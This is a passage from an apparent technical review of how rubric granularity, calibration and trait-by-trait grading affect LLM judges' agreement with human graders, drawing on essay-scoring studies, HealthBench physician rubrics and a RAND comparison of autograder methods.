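Llama was already well ahead of GPT-4o on this task with the original prompt, so the examples may have given GPT-4o information about the scale that Llama was already using. The edited prompt adds both background and examples, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

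Separate calls helped Llama more consistently than GPT-4o. Llama did significantly better with them on 11 of the 13 traits, while GPT-4o did significantly better on six and significantly worse on four.

### Combining traits by Pareto dominance

The overall columns measure agreement with people's overall grades, and the trait columns measure agreement with people's trait grades, so comparing the columns doesn't show which method better predicts an overall grade. Finding that out requires combining the judge's trait grades for each essay and comparing the result with the human overall grade.

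Huynh and colleagues combined the trait scores by Pareto dominance, under which one essay beats another only if it scores at least as high on every trait and higher on at least one. Suppose essays A and B both score 3 for conventions, but A scores 5 on each of the other four traits of task 1 and B scores 2. A dominates B. If B's score for conventions rises to 4, neither essay dominates, although A's mean is 4.6 and B's is 2.4. The rule then gives no winner to compare with the human preference.

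This can happen to most pairs. If five traits were independent and never tied, one essay would win on all five with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16. Real trait grades rise and fall together, so one essay wins on all five more often than that. But the judges' scores were fractional, because they were averages weighted by the probability of each grade, and trailing by 0.01 on one trait is enough to keep an essay from winning on all five.

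The next table takes the best result from each approach, always measured against people's overall grades.

| Judge and task | Judge's overall grade | Judge's traits, combined |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, task 1 | 0.437 | 0.401 |
| GPT-4o, task 4 | 0.695 | 0.682 |
| GPT-4o, task 6 | 0.644 | 0.644 |
| Llama, task 1 | 0.576 | 0.470 |
| Llama, task 4 | 0.700 | 0.710 |
| Llama, task 6 | 0.680 | 0.671 |

Trait grades did better than the overall grade once, by 0.01. Huynh and colleagues attribute the lower agreement partly to the conservative rule. This is plausible, but they tried no other rule on the essays. A plain mean, or the learned weights used for explanatory answers, would have decided far more pairs.

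They chose dominance because the two sets of human grades measure different things, and any weighting of the traits would have been arbitrary. The overall rubric for task 1 includes awareness of the audience, which ASAP++ leaves out. ASAP++ includes conventions such as spelling and grammar, which the overall graders were told to ignore. So the trait that blocked the verdict in the example above should not have affected the overall grade.

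On task 1, human trait grades, combined in the same way, had a tau of only 0.591 with human overall grades, so a judge that copied the trait grades perfectly would have scored no higher.

Huynh and colleagues also conclude that complex criteria reduce agreement. They point out that graders using the overall rubric for task 1 must weigh many things at once, and that GPT-4o agreed with people better on four of the five traits than on the overall grade, even with all the traits in one call. On tasks 4 and 6, where the overall rubrics are simpler, agreement was higher on the overall grade than on most traits. Llama's results don't fit this explanation, because on task 1 it agreed with people better on the overall grade than on any trait in every condition. The three rubrics also differ in topic, graders and scale, so complexity is one of several possible explanations.

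### A cleaner test on instruction-following

InfoBench avoids the mismatch because both kinds of grade cover the same criteria. It contains language models' responses to instructions with several requirements, such as a word limit and a table with a set number of columns. Three experts gave 250 responses an overall score from 1 to 5 and answered a yes-or-no question about each requirement. Huynh and colleagues scored the item lists by the share of "yes" answers.

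| Tau with experts' overall scores | GPT-4o | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, no examples | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Overall score, three examples | 0.585 | 0.578 |
| Items, one call | 0.340 | 0.183 |
| Items, separate calls | 0.474 | 0.421 |
| Items, edited | 0.459 | 0.424 |

The overall score did better with both judges, even without examples. One reason may be that the share of "yes" answers counts every requirement equally, while an expert might treat a missing table as a much worse fault than a description that is two words too long. The share also has few possible values when an instruction has few requirements, which creates ties.

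The single call did especially badly because the judges were heavily biased towards "yes", and when nearly every item passes, nearly every response gets the same score. Separate calls produced a distribution of answers closer to the experts'. Examples helped less with items than with overall scores, probably because they came from other instructions and so illustrated different questions.

Disagreement among the experts mattered more than any of these changes. When GPT-4o gave overall scores without examples, its tau was 0.792 on responses where all three experts gave the same score, 0.559 where only two agreed, and 0.220 where all three differed.

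### Longer rubrics and stricter judges

The original rubrics in these comparisons were long. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested whether the full text helps by giving five open-weight models either the whole rubric or only the scale and, for trait grading, the trait names. The essays came from ASAP 2.0, a newer collection with overall grades, and from two collections of essays by learners of English, ELLIPSE (graded on six traits) and DREsS (graded on three).

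Agreement here is quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. For Llama-3.1-70B, the strongest judge, the full rubric raised kappa on overall grades from 0.533 to 0.601. On traits it lowered kappa, from 0.321 to 0.235 on ELLIPSE and from 0.414 to 0.394 on DREsS. Kappa also varied widely by trait. With trait names only, it was 0.566 for cohesion and 0.203 for grammar on ELLIPSE.

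Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of several traits interfere with one another. Their figures point to a simpler cause, which is that the judge became stricter. Quadratic weighted kappa can be written as

kappa = 2rsₕsⱼ / (sₕ² + sⱼ² + b²)

where r is the correlation between human and judge grades, sₕ and sⱼ are their standard deviations, and b is the average gap between them. A judge can rank essays well and still get a low kappa if it marks everyone down. For grammar, the human grades had a standard deviation of 0.69, the judge's had 0.54, and the judge was 1.04 points too harsh on a five-point scale. A kappa of 0.203 then implies a correlation of about 0.50. For cohesion, where the judge was only 0.12 points too harsh, the implied correlation is about 0.58. The gap of 0.36 in kappa is a gap of 0.08 in correlation.

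The same calculation for all six ELLIPSE traits gives a mean correlation of about 0.51 with trait names and about 0.50 with the full rubric. These are approximations because the published figures are averages over two parts of the dataset. The longer rubric barely changed how the judge ranked the essays, but it made the judge grade four of the six traits more harshly. The apparent advantage of overall grading is also hard to interpret, because the overall grades and the trait grades belong to different essays by different students.

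A more detailed rubric can also make a model more lenient. Yoshida (2025), in *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, had four models grade 12,100 essays from an English test with a 375-word rubric, a 78-word version or no rubric. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B, either rubric was better than none, but the long one improved kappa by less than 0.01 over the short one. Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse with more detail because its grades rose further above the experts'. The human ratings had only three levels (low, medium and high), so this test could easily miss a small benefit from detail. All four models are also much weaker than current ones.

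LLM judges can differ far more in strictness than in how well they rank essays. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve models graded 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with human grades were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average grades differed by up to 219 points. Correcting each judge's average with 100 human-graded essays reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. Most of the remaining error came from disagreements about particular essays, which a constant correction can't fix.

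### RULERS: a fixed checklist with calibration

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combines a finer rubric with a correction for scale in a method called RULERS. A model first converts the human rubric into 20 checklist items grouped by trait. The judge uses the same list for every essay, so it doesn't reinterpret the rubric each time. It marks each item 0, 1 or 2 and supplies evidence, usually a quotation, which a program checks against the essay. A regression fitted to 200 human-graded texts then converts the results into a grade, and a further step adjusts the spread of grades to match that of human grades.

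RULERS had the highest kappa in 14 of 16 combinations of judge and dataset. With GPT-4o on ASAP 2.0, it reached 0.712, against 0.443 for a direct overall grade. Since the competing methods had no calibration, Hong and colleagues also applied the same calibration procedure to their final scores, using GPT-4o-mini:

| Method | ASAP 2.0, original | ASAP 2.0, calibrated | DREsS, original | DREsS, calibrated |
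|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.240 | 0.345 |
| Separate traits | 0.557 | 0.496 | 0.294 | 0.338 |
| Checklist (CheckEval) | 0.463 | 0.546 | 0.105 | 0.328 |
| RULERS | – | 0.708 | – | 0.529 |

The first three rows are the better evidence on granularity. After calibration, an overall grade and a checklist came almost equally close to people's grades on both datasets, and separate traits came no closer, so asking finer questions didn't by itself improve agreement.

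RULERS has an advantage over the calibrated methods it was compared with, because its regression uses essay length as well as the trait scores. A worked example in the paper's appendix shows this. Length matters a great deal on ASAP 2.0, where Kucia and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between human grades and word count. When two sets of grades have the same mean and spread, the kappa formula reduces to the correlation. A program that only counted words and matched the mean and spread of the human grades could therefore score around 0.7. RULERS scored between 0.683 and 0.718 on ASAP 2.0 with all four judges, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Length is a weaker explanation for its results on DREsS, where the correlation between length and human grades was 0.37 and RULERS still had a large lead.

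Hong and colleagues removed one component at a time, again with GPT-4o-mini. Besides the essays, they used summaries (SummHF) and short texts written from structured data (WebNLG).

| Version | ASAP 2.0 | DREsS | SummHF | WebNLG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.708 | 0.529 | 0.398 | 0.614 |
| Without the fixed checklist | 0.677 | 0.506 | 0.341 | 0.548 |
| Without evidence | 0.683 | 0.509 | 0.374 | 0.561 |
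| Without matching the human spread | 0.657 | 0.491 | 0.340 | 0.504 |

Every removal lowered agreement, and removing the step that matches the spread lowered it most. But on ASAP 2.0, every loss is smaller than the standard errors of the reduced versions, which run from 0.041 to 0.060. Only the fall from 0.614 to 0.504 on WebNLG is clearly larger than the uncertainty. None of these versions removed essay length, and none kept the calibration while replacing the 20 items with one overall grade, so how much the fine-grained checklist contributes is unknown.

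### Whether trait grades are separate measurements

Trait grades add information only if they measure different things. In Huynh and colleagues' study, each LLM judge's combined trait grades correlated with its own overall grades at a tau between 0.67 and 0.88. For human graders the range was 0.59 to 0.68, though different people gave the trait grades and the overall grades. The LLM judges may have a more consistent idea of quality, or the halo effect may lead them to give much the same grade for every trait.

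Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, show how easily an overall grade can pass for a grade on a specific trait. They used 140 essays by learners of English, with reference grades based on 12 consistent human raters. GPT-4.1's grades for language complexity had a rank correlation of 0.848 with the complexity reference, but its overall grades had a correlation of 0.927 with the same reference. For the writer's willingness to communicate, the correlation was 0.340 for the trait grades and 0.910 for the overall grades.

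Much of this is explained by the human reference grades. Those for overall quality correlated at 0.993 with those for complexity and 0.976 with those for willingness, so a good overall grade was bound to predict both. The raters graded each essay overall before grading its traits, which may have strengthened the link. High agreement with the human grades on a trait is therefore weak evidence that a judge has assessed that trait.

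Bannò and colleagues propose a stricter test of whether the judge can identify the traits on which an essay is unusually weak or strong compared with its own average. On a version of F1 that gives extra weight to precision, GPT-4.1 scored 33.7 out of 100 for weaknesses, against 31.4 for a single human rater and about 12 for guessing. For strengths, GPT-4.1 scored 32.0 and the human rater 34.6. Trait grades from both GPT-4.1 and the human rater contain some separate information about each trait, but much less than the high correlations suggest.

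Grading each trait in a separate call is meant to limit the halo effect, in which a judge's impression of one trait influences its grades for others. Sunkavalli measured this effect as the correlation that remains between trait grades after a statistical model accounts for the quality of the essay and the strictness of the judge. Among six cheaper models, separate calls reduced the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. Sunkavalli found no good evidence that the halo effect is stronger in LLM judges than in people. On two sets of English essays where LLMs and people graded the same traits, no LLM judge showed a stronger effect than the more affected of the two human raters.

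A halo effect can remain even when human raters grade each trait separately. Humphry and Heldsinger (2014), in *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity*, studied a writing test taken by about 87,000 pupils a year in Western Australia. Raters used a grid of nine criteria, most with the same number of levels. About 55% of pupils received the same score on at least seven of the nine, and total scores clustered around 9, 18 and 27, as they would if raters gave all 1s, all 2s or all 3s.

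This looked like a halo effect, so Humphry and Heldsinger had nine raters mark each script, each scoring a single criterion without seeing the other scores. The pattern persisted, even though a rater's impression of one criterion could no longer affect the score on another. Rewording overlapping criteria helped only a little. They then wrote a new rubric from about 100 sample scripts and gave each criterion as many levels as they could tell apart, from three for paragraphing to seven for vocabulary. The three peaks disappeared and did not return in the following years.

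They conclude that the grid had forced the scores together. If paragraphing has only three recognisable levels and the rubric has eight, a rater has to invent distinctions and may fall back on how good the script seems as a whole. The final step tests this imperfectly, because the new rubric also changed some criteria and all the descriptions. Unequal scales would also break up the peaks at multiples of nine even if raters still relied on a general impression. The single-criterion experiment is stronger evidence, and it applies directly to LLM judges. Scoring each trait in a separate call is the same remedy. The rubrics for ELLIPSE, DREsS and Sunkavalli's Brazilian essays all use the same scale for every trait.

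## Medical answers: four levels of rubric compared on HealthBench

HealthBench (Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) has both general criteria and criteria written for one particular question, for the same answers, so we can compare how well the two kinds work. The essay studies don't allow this comparison because essay graders apply the same traits to every student.

### What HealthBench contains

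HealthBench has 5,000 conversations about health, and a model must write the next reply in each. Some of the conversations are synthetic, and others come from people who were trying to make models fail. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) gives the same total.

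Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and an LLM grader, normally GPT-4.1, decides whether the reply meets it. A reply's score is the points it earns divided by the total of the positive points, as in the bus report. The overall score is the average over all conversations, limited to between 0 and 1 (*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, 2026).

Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, reproduce one of the physicians' rubrics. The user is in labour at a small rural health post with no surgical unit and asks what to do if there are complications. In paraphrase, the items are:

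| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Says that staff will arrange an urgent transfer if complications arise | +10 |
| Advises working with staff to find transport, and following their guidance meanwhile | +10 |
| Names warning signs, such as heavy bleeding or labour that doesn't progress | +9 |
| Stresses that time is critical and that a better-equipped facility matters | +9 |
| Lists common complications, such as a breech position | +8 |
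| Allows for scarce local resources and says where to seek help | +8 |
| Suggests fluids, walking and light pressure for prolonged labour | +7 |
| Suggests raising the hips if the umbilical cord slips out first | +7 |
| Suggests massage of the uterus, cold packs and salty water for bleeding after birth | +7 |
| Fails to advise calling for help and preparing for transfer | −10 |
| Advises "irrational" measures, such as light abdominal pressure or squatting for prolonged labour | −10 |
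| Advises manoeuvres that a woman in labour can't perform on herself | −10 |
| Advises unverified treatments, such as herbal steam for a fever | −10 |
| Advises pulling hard on the baby's head if the shoulders are stuck | −10 |

The positive items total 75 points. A reply that meets the first four items and allows for scarce resources earns 46 points. If it also recommends an impossible manoeuvre, it loses 10 and scores (46 − 10)/75 = 0.48.

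Experts wrote this rubric, but its items overlap and can conflict. Four of the positive items, worth 37 points in total, are largely about getting help or a transfer, and a fifth item deducts 10 points if the reply omits this. A reply that suggests light pressure for prolonged labour could gain 7 points under one item and lose 10 under another.

HealthBench also has two coarser levels. The first consists of five axes (accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness and instruction following) that apply to every conversation. The second consists of a few dozen criteria that many conversations share, which are narrower than the axes but broader than the specific items. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) quotes one of these criteria in full. Any reply that asks the user for more information fails it.

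### Checking the grader against physicians

Arora and colleagues tested their grader on the shared criteria. According to Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, the data contain 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one reply paired with one criterion. Nearly all cases had exactly two physicians. GPT-4.1's macro F1 against the physicians was 0.709, about as high as physicians' agreement with one another.

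Later checks gave similar results. On a random sample of 3,000 examples, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) measured a macro F1 of 0.707 for GPT-4.1 and 0.681 between physicians. *MeditronFO* (2026) used all 29,511 cases and measured 0.698 for Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, and 0.672 for physicians. The *MeditronFO* comparison is fair to the physicians because it uses individual verdicts rather than a majority label.

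However, Arora and colleagues' test included none of the criteria written for a single conversation, which make up most of HealthBench. A grader's strictness can differ between these and the shared criteria. For replies from the model gpt-oss-120b, the *MeditronFO* grader's scores were 6.4 points lower than OpenAI's published scores on the shared criteria, but higher on the full benchmark. Good agreement with physicians on the shared criteria is therefore weak evidence of agreement on the conversation-specific ones.

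### The four-level experiment

Dhole and Agichtein used HealthBench to compare four levels of rubric directly. Their judges were Qwen models of several sizes, and each had to tell a good answer from a bad one:

1. With no rubric, the judge gave each answer a single score.
2. With the axes, it checked the answer against the five general qualities.
3. With the shared criteria, it used a set that Dhole and Agichtein count as 37 (Borgohain and Mariathas count 34).
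4. With query-specific items, it used the list that physicians had written for that conversation.

At the last three levels, the judge received one criterion per call and gave a yes-or-no verdict, and HealthBench's formula turned the verdicts into a score. The judging was pointwise, meaning that the judge scored each answer separately, so the answer with the higher score counted as preferred.

Query-specific items consistently gave the highest accuracy. The shared criteria also beat using no rubric, but Dhole and Agichtein do not claim that the five axes did. Judges often marked both answers as meeting the coarser criteria, which produced many ties.

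In the later paper *ExecRubrics*, Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) reused bad answers from the first experiment in a test with 255 questions. With the five coarse axes, Qwen3-30B scored the good answer higher in 52% of pairs. Ties counted as errors, so a result near 50% doesn't mean it was guessing. GPT-5.5 chose correctly in 64% of pairs without a rubric, but it is a much stronger model and saw both answers together, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the axes.

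### How much of the gain could come from ties

Five yes-or-no criteria with equal weights allow only six different totals, while the 14 items for the woman in labour allow dozens. Part of the advantage of query-specific items could therefore come from producing fewer ties.

*ExecRubrics* includes a small test of this on 94 pairs of arguments from another dataset, ArgQuality. The judges used the same 14 criteria throughout, but gave either yes/no answers or scores from 1 to 10. The last two columns show the accuracies with half credit for ties.

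| Judge | Yes/no, ties wrong | 1–10, ties wrong | Yes/no, ties half | 1–10, ties half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 64.9% | 90.4% | 73.9% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 75.5% | 80.9% | 79.8% | 82.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.0% | 71.3% | 76.1% | 71.8% |

The wider scale helped Qwen3-14B a great deal under either rule. Giving ties half credit cut the gain for Qwen3-30B from 5.4 points to 2.6 and turned a 4.3-point gain for Llama into a 4.3-point loss. The samples are small, but they show that the way ties are scored can decide whether a finer scale looks better or worse, so the four-level comparison needs the same correction.

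### Why the bad answers favoured specific items

The way Dhole and Agichtein made the bad answers is a larger problem than ties. They prompted Qwen3-30B to answer each HealthBench question by following rubric items from other, randomly chosen questions. A bad answer to the question about the woman in labour might therefore be about storing insulin.

Such an answer can be accurate, clear and polite, so it may pass several of the general axes. But it will probably omit the transfer, the warning signs and the advice about bleeding, which are what the query-specific items check. Zhang's test on half-complete answers had the same weakness. The experiment shows that specific items can detect answers written to the wrong specification, but not that they would help a judge choose between two sensible answers to the right question.

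The answers labeled good are also not certain to be better. Physicians wrote them, but no panel of physicians confirmed that they were better than the alternatives. When Dhole and Agichtein's judge graded the physicians' answers with the physicians' rubric items, the average score was only 0.37. A judge without a rubric may therefore sometimes be right to prefer the model's answer.

The answers also differ in authorship, since a person wrote each good one and a Qwen model wrote each bad one. The judges were Qwen models too. LLM judges tend to favour text by models like themselves, which *EvidenceAgentBench* lists as a known fault. This bias can affect an overall score more than a judgement on whether the answer mentions heavy bleeding.

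The no-rubric condition produced one score from one call, while the other conditions added up many verdicts, so some of their advantage could come from averaging alone.

A fairer test would compare two answers written for the question being asked, by the same kind of author. Several physicians would choose the better answer without seeing the rubric, and other physicians would write the rubric items. The judge without a rubric would get as many calls and scale levels as the other judges, and ties would earn half credit. The test would also need a judge that reads the physicians' items but returns one overall score, to separate the value of the medical information from the effect of checking items one by one.

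### Medical tests with different answers and labels

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) meet one of these requirements by comparing answers to the same question that differ mainly in whether they contain an error. They drew 490 pairs from MedHallu, a dataset of correct and false answers to medical questions. Three judges scored the pairs with a generic rubric, with criteria that a model adapted to the question, or with highly specific criteria about expected facts. Ties earned half credit.

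With the generic rubric, accuracy depended heavily on the judge. The gap between judges narrowed as the criteria became more specific, since a judge needs less medical knowledge when the rubric states the relevant fact. Even the best combinations of judge and rubric missed some of the subtler errors.

Removing the fact-checking items from the most specific rubric lowered accuracy on difficult pairs from 79.2% to 66.2% and raised ties from 3.6% to 39%. Among pairs with different scores, these figures imply that accuracy fell much less, from about 80% to 77%. The items mainly helped the judge separate answers it would otherwise have scored equally. They had this advantage partly because the model that wrote them had access to information about the correct answer.

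Farrow and colleagues then tested the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench. The model o3 answered the questions, and another model, without using the rubric, inserted one clinical error into each answer, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction. The altered answers often got the same rubric score as the originals. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample of 117 pairs, and in 80.3% of their reviews they said that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

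The rubric for the woman in labour, for example, has no item about drug doses, so a reply could recommend a dangerous amount of a common painkiller without losing a point. Query-specific items work well for faults the physician anticipated but can be useless for others. Dhole and Agichtein's bad answers mostly had faults that the items were bound to catch.

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether finer rubrics help judges find incomplete answers. It compared a three-point scale, a five-point scale based on potential harm, and a checklist for each question. In one dataset, MedExpert, clinicians had recorded what each of 540 answers left out and how harmful the omission was. The paper measured AUC, the probability that a judge ranks a complete answer above an incomplete one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.50.

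| Rubric (AUC) | Llama 3.3 70B | OpenBioLLM 70B | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedExpert, three-point scale | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| MedExpert, five-point scale | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MedExpert, checklist | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| HealthBench, three-point scale | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| HealthBench, five-point scale | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| HealthBench, checklist | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

The checklist looks excellent on HealthBench because the test is circular. DeLucia and colleagues had no clinicians' verdicts on those answers, so they had GPT-4.1 apply the physicians' items and treated its results as ground truth. Because the judges then applied the same items, DeLucia and colleagues exclude these figures from their conclusions.

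On MedExpert, where clinicians supplied the labels, judges using checklists did no better than guessing. But a model had written those checklists from two similar HealthBench examples, so the result isn't evidence against checklists written by physicians. The judges are also much weaker than current models. Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of cases.

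*LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark with automatically generated rubrics, reports a more favourable result, with a correlation of 0.54 between a rubric-based grader's scores and physicians' scores, against 0.26 for an ordinary LLM judge. Only two physicians took part, and the reported p-values imply about 50 cases. The physicians may also have marked the same criteria as the grader before scoring, which would favour the rubric-based grader.

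### How far physician disagreement limits a judge

Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases in HealthBench's grader check and marked 77% of criteria as met. If two physicians judged 1,000 cases at these rates, both would say "met" on about 658, both would say "not met" on about 117, and they would disagree on 225. When one physician marked a criterion as not met, the other would agree only about half the time (117/230). Their macro F1 with each other would be about 0.68, close to the two measured values.

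Borgohain and Mariathas modeled the verdicts statistically to explain this disagreement. Differences in physicians' overall strictness account for 2.4% of the variance and differences between criteria for 15.8%, while neither explains the remaining 81.8%. The researchers describe most of the limit on agreement as structural, because medical specialty, the wording of criteria and the length of replies explained little of the disagreement.

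The 81.8% remainder includes both disagreement and real differences between replies that meet a criterion and replies that don't, because the model has no separate term for the reply. With two verdicts per case, the variance due to disagreement is about half the disagreement rate, or 0.225/2 = 0.113. That is 62% of the total variance of 0.181. Subtracting the 2.4% for strictness leaves about 60% for physicians differing over particular cases. The other 22 points of the remainder are differences between the cases themselves.

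Some of the disagreement seems avoidable. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where medicine had no settled answer. Clearer conversations might therefore reduce disagreement, though these categories explain only about 3% of its variation. The analysis doesn't test whether query-specific items would also reduce it, because all the physicians' verdicts were on shared criteria.

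Physician disagreement limits the macro F1 a judge can reach, but the limit is above GPT-4.1's 0.709, which Borgohain and Mariathas suggest mostly reflects that disagreement and not a weakness of the model. In the example with 1,000 cases, a judge could match every unanimous verdict and one physician on every split, for an average agreement of 77.5% + 22.5%/2 = 89%. If it marked all the split cases as not met, its F1 would be 0.92 for "met" and 0.80 for "not met", a macro F1 of 0.86. The practical limit is somewhat lower because two physicians sometimes agree by chance, but it is still above 0.709.

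Han and Kim's results also suggest that disagreement among physicians isn't the only obstacle. They removed cases where the physicians were tied and took the majority vote of five recent LLM judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 at a low reasoning setting. The judges' macro F1 against the physicians' majority was only 0.681, and edits to the criteria brought no detectable improvement.

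## RAND's comparison of one rubric prompt with item lists and split criteria

On HealthBench, the finest rubric gave the best results, although the way the bad answers were made favoured it. The main evidence that finer rubrics can do worse comes from RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026). It compares five ways of turning an expert rubric into a grade and recommends the simplest, a single prompt containing the whole rubric. The results are good evidence against letting a model split a rubric into parts, but much weaker evidence against item lists that experts wrote.

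### The five methods

All five methods are pointwise and start from the same expert rubric:

1. Single rubric. One call gives the judge the instructions, the question, the text and the full scoring scale, and the judge returns a grade.
2. Metaprompting. Before any grading, a model rewrites the rubric, adding an expert persona, a decision rule for each score, worked examples and an output format.
3. List of items. The judge checks one item of the expert rubric per call and answers 0 or 1. The sum is the grade.
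4. Criteria decomposition. A model, o4-mini, splits the rubric into a few criteria and gives each one several subcriteria with their own scales. An optimiser then finds weights that bring the weighted total as close as possible to the grades of 85 synthetic texts.
5. Prompt optimisation. DSPy, a software library, tries variations of the instructions, adds graded examples, and keeps the version with the lowest error on synthetic texts.

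Only item lists and criteria decomposition are designed to make grading finer. Experts wrote the list items, and a model wrote the subcriteria. Dev and colleagues used lists for technical answers with definite required elements and decomposition for more subjective judgements, so no dataset received both. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of who wrote the parts from the effect of the kind of text.

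GPT-4.1 wrote each synthetic text to match a target score, and o4-mini graded it with the rubric. The pipeline kept a text only if the grade matched the target score and the text was not too similar to existing ones. An expert then reviewed the set and corrected any wrong grades.

### The datasets and judges

| Dataset | Texts | Human grade | Finer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 235 argumentative essays by school students | Overall grade from 1 to 6, by two or three experts | Decomposition |
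| HarmBench | 596 model responses to harmful requests | How many of three people judged that the model had complied | Decomposition |
| BioTAQ | 48 answers to specialised biology questions | Score on a list of 1 to 22 items, averaged over three experts | List of items |
| TwistDNA | 70 logs of agents attempting computational biology tasks | Task success from 0 to 6, by one expert | List of items |

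The essays are a small sample from the PERSUADE 2.0 corpus, which contains more than 25,000 essays on 15 prompts (*A large-scale corpus for assessing written argumentation*). BioTAQ comes from an earlier RAND report, *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025). RAND has withheld both biology sets because of the risk of misuse.

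The judges were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the "mini" version of each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their error was measured as mean absolute error, expressed as a fraction of the scale. On the essays, an error of 0.13 is about two thirds of a grade.

### What the 9 to 25 points measure

The report's headline finding is that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points relative to two baseline judges. On HarmBench, the baseline was Prometheus 1, an older open model trained for grading, which had an error of 0.346. GPT-4.1 with the single rubric had an error of 0.098, about 25 points lower. On TwistDNA, the baseline was GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in its family, which had an error of 0.129. GPT-4.1 had an error of 0.038, 9 points lower.

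Both baselines also used the single-rubric prompt. The 9 to 25 points therefore measure the advantage of a stronger judge model, not the effect of rubric granularity. Decomposition also beat Prometheus on HarmBench by 11 to 17 points with four of the five judges, but it was much worse than the single rubric with every judge.

### Results for the finer methods

The relevant comparison for granularity is between methods that use the same judge. Dev and colleagues publish the errors for this comparison but no significance tests. The means in the last row are simple averages over the five judges.

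| Judge | PERSUADE, single | PERSUADE, split | HarmBench, single | HarmBench, split | BioTAQ, single | BioTAQ, items | TwistDNA, single | TwistDNA, items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.038 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 | 0.142 | 0.114 | 0.218 | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.041 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 | 0.155 | 0.105 | 0.196 | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.045 | 0.076 |
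| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 | 0.167 | 0.146 | 0.251 | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.105 | 0.131 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.133 | 0.387 | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.060 | 0.081 |
| Mean | 0.129 | 0.156 | 0.119 | 0.257 | 0.168 | 0.146 | 0.058 | 0.092 |

Splitting the rubric raised the error in all ten comparisons. On HarmBench, the error at least roughly doubled, and the confidence intervals are far apart for every judge. On the essays, the increase was smaller, and for GPT-4.1 it was only 0.002.

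On TwistDNA, the expert item lists did worse than the single rubric prompt with all five judges. On BioTAQ, they did worse with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o but better with the other three judges, and their mean error was lower. Nearly all of that advantage comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, since the other four judges average about 0.144 with either method. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle to handle many criteria in one prompt. The lists also narrowed the range of errors across judges, from 0.120–0.263 to 0.136–0.155. Farrow and colleagues found the same narrowing when they made medical criteria more specific.

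Dev and colleagues conclude from their significance tests on TwistDNA that item lists had no effect, but those tests were too strict. To allow for 20 tests, they both multiplied each p-value by 20 and divided the significance threshold by 20. With only one of these corrections, GPT-4o with an item list was significantly better than the GPT-4.1 nano baseline (p = 0.043). Like the headline result, this mostly reflects the difference between the two models.

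### Rewritten and optimised prompts

The other two methods also did worse than the single rubric on average:

| Mean error of five judges | PERSUADE | HarmBench | BioTAQ | TwistDNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.168 | 0.058 |
| Rewritten by a model | 0.135 | 0.454 | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| Automatically optimised | 0.258 | 0.205 | 0.215 | 0.190 |

Some of these failures seem to come from faults in particular prompts. On HarmBench, four judges had an error of 0.436 or 0.437 with the rewritten rubric. On TwistDNA, four judges had an error of 0.188 with the optimised prompt. Different models rarely have such similar errors, so these prompts probably led them to give nearly every text the same grade. The optimised essay prompt that Dev and colleagues publish asks for a score from 1 to 4, although the experts graded from 1 to 6.

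The rewritten essay rubric is finer-grained than the original, because the judge assigns a level on each of five dimensions before giving an overall score. The rules for combining these levels are faulty, since an essay at level 3 on every dimension matches no overall score; a 3 overall requires at least one dimension at level 2. The judges still did almost as well with this rubric as with the original. They may have scored each essay as a whole and made little use of the rules.

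### How many parts, and how long a list

Dev and colleagues also varied the size of the tree for the essays, using two to four criteria with two to four subcriteria each. Two models split the criteria, and three judges graded the essays. The published results cover 51 combinations, and all the errors come from the 85 synthetic essays.

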